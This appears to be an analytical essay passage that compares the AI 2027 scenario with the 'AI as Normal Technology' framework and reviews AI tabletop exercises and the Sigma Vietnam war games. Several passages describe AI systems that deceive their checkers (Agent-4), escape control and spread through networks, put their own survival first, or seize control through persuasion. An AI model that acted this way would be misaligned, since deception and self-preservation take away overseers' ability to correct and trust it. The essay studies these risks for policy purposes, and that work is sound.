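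"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent for slow adoption. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and the appearance of electric power in the productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines. The paper also notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Learning is also slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how quickly road testing could expand.

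For the same reason, "AI as Normal Technology" doubts that an AI with the wrong goals would get the chance to cause a catastrophe. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and the robot stole them, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

Agent-4 directly challenges this argument, since it has learned how to look good to the people and systems checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour, but treat it as an engineering problem. AI also improves the detection of deception, and defenders can examine a system's internals. The question of whether the tests would work is close to step 3 in Ruth and Omar's table, and it can't be answered with a scenario or a theory of diffusion.

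"AI as Normal Technology" is a little inconsistent about whether research can settle disagreements over AI risk. It compares catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The true chance was always close to zero or one, and more measurement settled which. By that comparison, research should eventually bring people together on AI as well. Yet the paper also considers consensus among experts unlikely, because the camps weigh evidence differently and no finding will change that.

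### Why the framework has no storyline

People at the AI Futures Project have asked Narayanan and Kapoor what they think 2027 will look like, and the two answer that it will be much like 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045, and explain why in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also titled AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest reason for not writing a scenario is that people can predict technical capabilities better than social effects. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was very accurate about the technology, but its predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, as he later conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that institutions and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so a single path would understate the range of possible outcomes. They also doubt that anyone can see far enough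 ahead, since someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities that the 2023 collaboration relied on. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor instead favor policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever worldview is correct.

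*AI 2027* has so far been more accurate about the automation of coding than about Chinese policy. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the early-2026 chapter, which covers coding automation, "very on-point". The mid-2026 chapter was more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government pools the country's AI research and commits fully to the race, but the team saw no sign that this had happened. The largest error among the scenario's numerical predictions was about how much the public would care about AI.

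### Putting a policy into a story

The AI Futures Project makes a narrower case for scenarios, one that doesn't depend on predicting the future correctly. When the group wrote a pause agreement into a story, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny", it noticed that the agreement needed verification technology. The group lists several other faults that it thinks the method can expose.

- A proposal may have little content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of advanced AI may find, on trying to write the next scene, that they have no plan beyond approving of democracy.
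- It may rely on a poor analogy. Retraining programmes helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI can do all office work and then solves robotics, it can also do the jobs that people have retrained for.
- It may assume that people ignore their own interests. Countries that sign a treaty while racing each other will probably look for ways out of it, and a writer has to decide what they try.
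- It may not touch the main problem. A law making AI companies liable for damage could prevent some risky releases, but it is hard to see what it would change for OpenBrain in the autumn of 2027, with a distrusted system in the building and a rival two months behind.

The group treats the exercise as a minimum standard. Similarly, a client can reasonably ask a construction firm for blueprints and cost estimates, though submitting them doesn't mean the firm deserves the contract.

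A supporter of liability laws could reply that the last story is the wrong one, and that in a world of gradual change courts would have years to make companies pay for damage. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says the argument should then move to which story is more plausible. That seems right, but it also shows that the method can expose gaps in a plan on the planner's own assumptions without settling disagreement about those assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor could test their favoured policies against a story of slow diffusion and find that they work.

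Scenario scrutiny also depends on the writer's idea of how people behave. The group recommends asking whether every actor in the story is doing what best serves its interests. One reader objected that some leaders act on impulse or injured pride, so a story full of rational governments might be misleading. The group's only evidence is its own examples. Nobody has compared the method with, for example, giving the same draft treaty to an arms-control specialist with a checklist, who might well have spotted the missing verification technology too.

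### What readers took from the two texts

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended *AI 2027* while noting that nobody can know the future. He valued it for drawing attention to important questions and illustrating the possible effects of emerging risks, which does not imply that he agreed with its dates.

The most senior official known to have read AI 2027 is the American vice-president, JD Vance, who mentioned it to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if things went wrong, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. OpenBrain faces the same dilemma in the story, but Vance could easily have held this view before reading it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also consulted the project while preparing its own scenarios.

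The framework had a different kind of success. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries told them it matched how they had already been thinking, at a time when hype about AI was making them doubt themselves. *Stanford, are you awake?*, a manifesto critical of the university's enthusiasm for AI, adopts the label as a principle and calls for governing AI "as a normal technology". In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar predicted that the phrase could become a catchphrase and that people would misinterpret it.

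Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they had probably misunderstood the essay. Its framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly, so whether a new model disappoints or impresses people is not evidence for or against it. Agreement based on disappointment with a model is as fragile as the shifts in opinion that followed the news in 2023.

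The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not make a technology ordinary. Its writer still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but because AI is *not* normal and its users must not slow down their defences.

### The attack on the dates

Critics of *AI 2027* focused on its timetable. One commenter on a forum post about the scenario offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. More technical criticism focused on the model used to forecast when coding would be automated.

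That model started from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. The length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. Kokotajlo and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the doublings would keep getting faster, and this matters enormously. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, enough to go from a one-hour task to one of about six working months, then take 40 months at a constant rate. If each doubling instead takes a tenth less time than the one before, the total is

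4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 26 months.

Under this second assumption, even infinitely many doublings would take no more than 40 months, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length by a fixed date. The two assumptions are hard to distinguish with only a few years of data. In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique, mainly of the accelerating curve.

In July 2025 the team pushed its model's median date for automated coding back by a year and a half. In November it added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its medians were somewhat later. In December it replaced a graph whose curve contained a mistake. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were saying that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement over acceleration. They added two other methods, one of which extrapolates how much AI speeds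 up programmers.

Readers of a story set in 2027 are likely to miss the difference between a most likely year and a median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% across later years, 2027 can be the most likely single year and still probably be wrong.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

| Date of forecast | What they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
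| April 2025 | AI that can do virtually everything top humans can | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | The same | 2030 | 2035 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| November 2026 | AI researchers worth more to a company than the best human team | 2027 | 2027 |

(The dates are medians, except those from November 2026, which are the year in which both think the milestone will probably arrive.)

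The forecasts therefore moved later and then earlier again. News articles about the later dates prompted Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead to publish a clarification in January 2026. The Longterm Wiki summarises it as showing gradual rather than dramatic shifts. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the story's pace. For example, AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

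AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the team estimated that AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

The biggest change came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect the AI researchers described in the table's last row to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

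This supports the story's central mechanism but counts against the team's forecasting model. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Other forecasters underestimated progress too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most.

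Nobody surveyed readers before and after the revisions, so it is unclear whether the later dates reduced the agreement *AI 2027* had won. Events have moved more slowly than the scenario predicted, but its date for superintelligence, December 2027, is still a year away. Coverage in early 2026 suggests that some journalists took the revised forecasts as a change of mind about the danger, which is a risk for any argument that people remember by its year. The best available test involves the two groups of writers themselves.

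### What the two sides signed together

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop at which Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini, who had worked on neither text, drafted a statement from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it several times until it represented their views. The resulting essay appeared in Asterisk on 12 November 2025, signed by Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper.

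| Shared point | What they left open |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | How long that period will last |
| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether it can come from the laboratory or needs slow feedback from the real world |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
| 4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks then | Whether those failures end within about ten years or last much longer |
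| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it could matter |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| 7. Current AI must not control critical systems by itself | Whether it could do so later, after rigorous checks |
| 8. Developers should face transparency rules and independent audits | |
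| 9. Governments need their own technical expertise | |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | |
| 11. A secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether AI improving itself would cause such a jump or run into bottlenecks |

The plot of *AI 2027* contributed much to only a few of these points, most clearly the last. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, a few dozen American officials know what those systems can do, and the British government learns nothing about them because its agreement covers only models released to the public. The warning about critical systems also fits the story, although Narayanan and Kapoor had their own reasons for keeping people in control.

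Much more of the list was already in the framework. The April essay had recommended transparency requirements, government expertise, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for researchers as policies that would help whatever AI turned out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped that people with very different beliefs would agree on these policies. The first, third and tenth points are close to their account of benchmarks and diffusion. Before the joint essay, they had written that they cared more about common ground on policy than about shared beliefs.

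The shared forecasts, though, seem to come from the choice of question rather than from either text. The 2023 collaboration narrowed its disagreement by asking about the next thousand years, while this group did so by asking about the next three or four. The Kokotajlo side agreed to the fourth point "only barely", and at a time when its median dates were at their latest.

That point has not lasted. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody slows development, which is hard to square with expecting no strong AGI before 2029. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan still defended his framework as correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself. He and Kapoor had already admitted that they would more likely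 be wrong in that case. So METR's estimate concerns an event that both sides regard as important, but it has changed only one side's view so far.

The agreement on policy has held up better, and nobody has withdrawn support for audits or transparency. But the two sides' priorities are now far apart. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The same day, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society and how institutions can become more resilient. The joint essay would not help an official choose between these priorities, because none of its eleven points mentions a pause.

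## AI tabletop exercises with experts and officials

A reader who disagrees with *AI 2027* can dismiss it, but someone playing the American president in a tabletop exercise with a similar story has to decide what to do next. These exercises also suit officials, few of whom could spare eight weeks to compare forecasts. RAND, an American research organisation that works on public policy and security, has run hundreds of them about AI, according to its page on the "Day After" AGI Games.

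### Two hours as the president's advisers

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, expect Washington to make most of its AGI policy in response to crises. They want to learn beforehand what officials would wish they had ready. Their sessions follow an older RAND method, also called "Day After", and run like this:

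1. Ten to 16 people, who need no preparation, sit down as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and answers their questions. Unless the story says otherwise, players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today.
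3. The group discusses its aims and the options that its imaginary staff has prepared, and recommends a response to the president.
4. In the second turn the expert reports that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the group deliberates again.
5. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working out what somebody could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or soften it.

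Players represent the interests of their post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A notetaker records the questions that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities players wanted (including those only implied), and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought the government should have written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with very different groups. In autumn 2025, Rich Girven, a team member, counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players a session.

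### Robot Insurgency and the question of blame

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies cannot say who is responsible. Players gave different advice depending on whom they blamed for the attack.

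| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Cooperate at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

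The first and last of these responses are nearly impossible to combine, because a government would have to mobilise against China while asking for its close help in dealing with an AI that is loose on both countries' networks.

The 2023 forecasting collaboration spent eight weeks looking for a question whose answer would change views on both sides, and its best one was expected to close about a twentieth of the gap. For RAND's players, "Who did this?" was a far stronger crux, and the second turn answered it. In that turn, set a week later, investigators confirm that AI agents acted on their own, that the agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories, and that nobody knows what they want. Players in all four sessions then called international cooperation, including with China, vital. The scenario gave them an answer that a real committee might wait months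 for or never get.

Even before they knew the culprit, players also agreed on much of what the government lacked. They wanted ways to quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace its origin. They also wanted to be able to shut down particular robots and vehicles without switching off everything, which would mean working with the manufacturers, some of them abroad. In all four sessions they asked for a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. Some proposals, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, would help no matter who was behind the attack.

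The story exposed practical gaps, much as writing out its own pause agreement did for the AI Futures Project. When asked what to unplug first, players had no good answer and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. In one session, someone pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks the government needed to coordinate its response.

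But the agreement is looser than a list of shared recommendations suggests. Smith and colleagues report what players raised, but did not ask them to vote on the items or rank them. The two groups that discussed public messaging agreed that the government needed a strategy but disagreed about what it should tell people to do. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

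### When the second turn leaves the question open

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions that began with American intelligence learning that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

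This second turn added another disputed claim, and the players stayed divided. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about urgency. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass normal government procedures.

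These positions are familiar from the wider debate about AI risk, and the players probably already held them. In Robot Insurgency, announcing a fact resolved the central disagreement, but no briefing could settle the questions central to Two Moonshots, which were what AGI is and how dangerous it would be.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. The scenario begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI, which causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND's American series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany,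 the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members whose government had paid for a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appears with equal abilities and few safeguards. Anyone can download it, so the government can no longer control the problem through one company.

| Scenario | Sessions | What players argued about | What they thought was missing |
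|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Whether China's progress or AI itself was the greater danger | Government knowledge of the most advanced AI; a framework for dealing with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Whether AI transforms biological threats or only amplifies them; whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups | Above all, surveillance that detects outbreaks early |
| FlowGPT | 3 | When attacks become a national crisis; whether to share intelligence widely or only with close allies | Agreed crisis thresholds; independent testing of AI models |

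The agreement in the last column seems to come partly from asking for measures that are useful in many situations. Disease surveillance catches natural outbreaks too, so someone who doubts that AI will ever design a plague can still support it. Narayanan and Kapoor started from a framework and reached a similar kind of policy by looking for measures that help whichever worldview turns out to be correct.

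The European sessions also show that abstract and concrete arguments can work together. Shamir and colleagues based their scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a general assessment of the evidence on AI risks, and used the scenario to make officials apply the report. Without agreed thresholds, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

RAND has since extended the method to the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption from AI. AI firms have also been drawing up "day after" scenarios for a public revolt, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

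### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, players guide events over a simulated decade in about four hours. Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived it after taking part in a three-person role-play about AI in 2017 that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

In the standard version, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each round, which covers two years, every team chooses two policy actions and decides how to allocate its AI research effort. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator decides the results using scores for each team's money and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Advances in research also cause harmful side effects, which teams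 can try to contain.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. The lessons come from the three people who ran the games. A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, gave each of them a summary of the records they had kept, asked each to list answers to three questions separately, and then led a session in which the three grouped their answers. Written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the study relies on memory.

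The facilitators saw several patterns recur. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Teams usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the bloc losing the race often used military force to stop the other from using its most advanced AI. Cooperation was hard, and governments usually had to impose it. Teams often deceived one another even after signing an agreement, and they routinely stole one another's AI models or research secrets.

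The study clearly documents a change in the facilitators' views. In the 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made them much more worried about a race, particularly one that leads to war between states. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. Each of them had run between 15 and 20 games, which is much more exposure than a player gets in one afternoon.

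The designers also partly built some of the lessons into the game. They wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and the facilitators then reported that governments fell behind in most games. This is some evidence about the players, who could have acted early and mostly didn't. But it can't show how far real governments would fall behind, because the designers set the companies' pace. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and that they pushed the stories in particular directions, knowingly or not.

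### Playing AI 2027

The AI Futures Project turned its scenario *AI 2027* into a tabletop exercise, and invites other groups to run it or to have the team run it for them. AI abilities advance at the same pace as in the scenario, but the players can steer events away from both of its written endings.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a tabletop exercise. About a dozen people took part, including one playing a president, one playing a chief of staff and one man representing everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which made it not evil but willing to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

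Adler valued seeing the world from the position of a misaligned AI trying to succeed. But his reaction is weak evidence about whether the exercise can persuade sceptics, because he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

Another player tried two versions with different starting assumptions. In one, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the player expected in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent one while American officials and companies behaved as usual, and the AIs won easily.

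The player attributed this to leverage. The United States has more computing power and more allies, and in the first game even China was glad to get a deal that gave it some share of the future. In the second, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

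Two games are too few to show how much of the difference in outcome came from the altered assumption and how much from the players or the dice. But the organisers had chosen the largest difference between the games beforehand, and a player who attended only the first might have left optimistic about a pause, while one who attended only the second might have thought it hopeless.

The player came away worried that AIs could take control through persuasion alone, well before they were superhuman at everything, but wasn't sure that real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the game. That doubt is sensible, because although players can learn that persuasive AI would be dangerous, the facilitator decides whether each attempt at persuasion works. Someone else who had played both the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours, and a 90-minute game thought they had learned about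 as much from the short one. They wished outcomes in both depended less on a game master's hurried decisions.

The AI Futures Project also uses its exercises as evidence. When a reader of *AI 2027* suggested strategies that the story had left out, the group replied that none of them had come up in its war games, but conceded that the players might have lacked imagination. Its later scenario, *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, also drew on tabletop exercises. Because the games start from the group's scenarios and then inform the next ones, a match between a game and a scenario is weak evidence for either.

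### Agreement inside the story

RAND's players accept for two hours that the crisis has happened. Nobody asks them how likely it is, and a player who thinks the idea is silly has no obvious moment to say so. They agree on what to do if it happens. Ruth and Omar, the invented pair with very different estimates of AI risk, could both play Robot Insurgency, agree on every recommendation and leave with their estimates unchanged.

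One of their cruxes was step 3, whether AI systems would pursue goals their developers did not intend and whether tests would miss it. Three of the exercises settle that question without evidence. In the Robot Insurgency script, AI agents have escaped control. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator decides how safe an advanced system is, and in the AI 2027 exercise, a dice roll determines the AI's values.

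Some of the agreement reached in an exercise can carry over into real policy, but participants may still disagree about spending if they differ on how likely the crisis is. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of a crisis like Robot Insurgency in the next ten years at 6%, and Omar puts it at 0.5%. After the exercise, both think a $1 billion backup communications network would prevent $50 billion of damage if the crisis came. Ruth would build the network because to her it is worth 0.06 × $50 billion = $3 billion. Omar would not, because to him it is worth only 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million.

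Now suppose a back channel to Beijing would cost $10 million and prevent $5 billion of damage. Omar values it at $25 million, so he supports it too. A measure is worth its cost when the probability of the crisis exceeds the cost divided by the damage prevented. That threshold is 2% for the network and 0.2% for the back channel. Exercises should therefore produce real agreement most easily on measures that are cheap or that also help in other emergencies. Smith and colleagues don't price their players' proposals, so it is hard to tell which ones the more sceptical players would pay for.

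Participants in these exercises play roles, so what they say may not be what they think. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary, for example, is supposed to defend the Treasury's interests.

An exercise could also change people's beliefs unintentionally. Tversky and Kahneman found that a plausible cause makes an outcome seem more likely, and players in a two-hour crisis exercise encounter many plausible causes. If players overestimate the risk afterwards because the story was vivid, they may agree for a bad reason, and their agreement may fade with the memory. Smith and colleagues do not report asking players before or after the exercise how likely they thought the event was, or contacting them later. Their closest measure is the question at the end of the second turn about players' earlier decisions, which shows how players reacted to new facts in the story.

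### Who played and who paid

The four Robot Insurgency sessions had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth session, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Any agreement common to all four sessions therefore came from one group with 11 officials and three groups made up mostly of analysts.

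RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, and people who had shown an interest in the subject. It then added people recommended by invitees and its own AI experts. This is a reasonable way to find people who can discuss the topic, but it misses officials who think AI risk is a distraction, and a government would need some of them to agree too.

The players of Intelligence Rising were an even more selected group, since most groups heard about the game by word of mouth. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members already worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, student groups, think tanks and four AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not list government departments as a category, though some may be among the three groups they class as "other". In at least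 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

The money also came largely from people who take these risks seriously. Donors whose gifts helped pay for Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy (which also funded the 2023 forecasting collaboration), Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise, since players disagreed freely and RAND reported it. The choice of scenario has more influence on what players discuss. Robot Insurgency says it deliberately leaned towards the risk of losing control of AI, because people often describe that risk as very large.

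### Preparation or persuasion

Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", which answers much of the criticism. People can hold a fire drill without agreeing on how likely a fire is, and a drill that reveals a locked exit is useful even if the building never burns. On this view, it doesn't matter that Ruth and Omar leave with different estimates, as long as the government learns that it has no way to shut down a fleet of hijacked vehicles.

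RAND has proposed a way to test preparedness as well. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as a rapid way to trace the attack, and see whether players cope better. That would show which of the requested capabilities help, but not whether any government department has built one because of an exercise.

The same defence does not work for Intelligence Rising, because persuasion is one of its aims. The first purpose that CSER lists for the game is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies. Its organisers survey players before and after the exercise, which is the right kind of evidence, and say that they will publish results "shortly". The 2024 preprint cited an evaluation by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, and the journal version still described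 the evaluations as forthcoming in February 2025. No results appear to have been published since, so the only people known to have changed their minds over those 43 games are the three who ran them.

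## The Sigma war games and later exercises that officials did or did not act on

The organisers of AI exercises have published almost nothing about what their players believed afterwards. Historians know more about some older games because the players were senior American officials who left letters and memos. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon simulated a war in Southeast Asia in a series of games called Sigma. The games repeatedly suggested that bombing would not defeat the communist side in Vietnam and that American troops would get stuck there. The United States bombed North Vietnam anyway, sent about half a million troops, and failed to save South Vietnam.

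An exercise changes policy only if players come to believe something because of the game, their belief reaches whoever makes the decision, and the decision-maker sees it as a reason to choose differently. The Sigma papers show problems at all three steps.

### How the Pentagon played Vietnam

The Joint War Games Agency, a Pentagon office, organised the series. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, estimate that each game took almost 1,000 hours to design and run. For the game of 6–9 April 1964, the *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (Joint War Games Agency, 1964) lists three teams of about 15 players. Blue played the United States, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and Yellow played China. Each team sent its moves to a control group, which decided what happened using its own judgement instead of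 fixed rules, then described the new situation. The April game had only two moves.

The first game, in 1962, suggested that the war would be long. The Red team explained afterwards that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. In the 1964 games, Blue tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The game's director concluded that the North could probably withstand any attack by South Vietnam's aircraft and commandos and still keep up the pressure in the South. In a Hoover Institution (2024) podcast, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the institution's war-gaming programme, described the April result as a war of many years involving more than 500,000 American soldiers. Officials played again that September and reached much the same result.

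In the September game, American ground troops arrived on 26 February 1965, ten days before real Marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March. This similarity is not surprising, because the people playing Blue were also planning the war. The enemy's response was harder to predict, but in both the games and the war, Hanoi answered the bombing by sending more troops south.

| Official | Post in 1964 | Connection with the games | View or action afterwards |
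|---|---|---|---|
| Curtis LeMay | Air Force chief of staff | Played | Complained that control undervalued air power |
| Earle Wheeler | Army chief of staff, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Led the team playing North Vietnam | By 1968, resisted civilians who wanted a quick withdrawal |
| Maxwell Taylor | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs until mid-1964 | Played | Advised against sending major ground forces in 1965 |
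| McGeorge Bundy | National Security Advisor | Played | Dismissed the games as biased |
| John McCone | Director of the CIA | Played | Lost confidence in bombing |
| George Ball | Under Secretary of State | Used the April results | Argued against bombing |
| Robert McNamara | Defense Secretary | Received the results | Thought they put emotion above calculation |

### From play to belief

In January 1964, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, had recommended bombing North Vietnam. *Chairmen in Crisis*, an official history (Poole and Andrade, 2013), describes a paper that the Chiefs completed on 14 April, five days after the year's first Sigma game. In it, LeMay and the head of the Marine Corps still wanted to expand operations "immediately", while Wheeler and Taylor still saw no reason to change the existing policy. These positions show no sign that the game had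 changed any of the men's views.

Ball used the results in a list of awkward questions that he sent to Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, on 31 May. The list survives with his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball)*. One question was why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent war game had shown that they would not work. Schneider and Ganz count Ball among the players whose confidence fell, but the letter suggests that he knew the April game through colleagues who had played it. He had also begun to doubt the plans for other reasons.

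The critics also had a fair case. Ball's colleagues told him that the game was crude and that the 60 days it allowed for action were too short. Nobody could calculate how much bombing Hanoi would endure or how long American voters would support a war, so control had to guess. According to Schneider, players were especially angry about the guesses on public opinion. Anyone who disliked the outcome could blame control, much as a sceptic in one of RAND's AI exercises could blame the script.

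Repeating the game answers part of this objection, because the September result made it less likely that the April result was a fluke. But if the experts in every control group share the same mistaken idea about Hanoi, every game will repeat the mistake. Schneider argues that 60 games with similar findings would be much harder to dismiss than one, though this is true only if the games have different umpires with different assumptions.

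### From player to president

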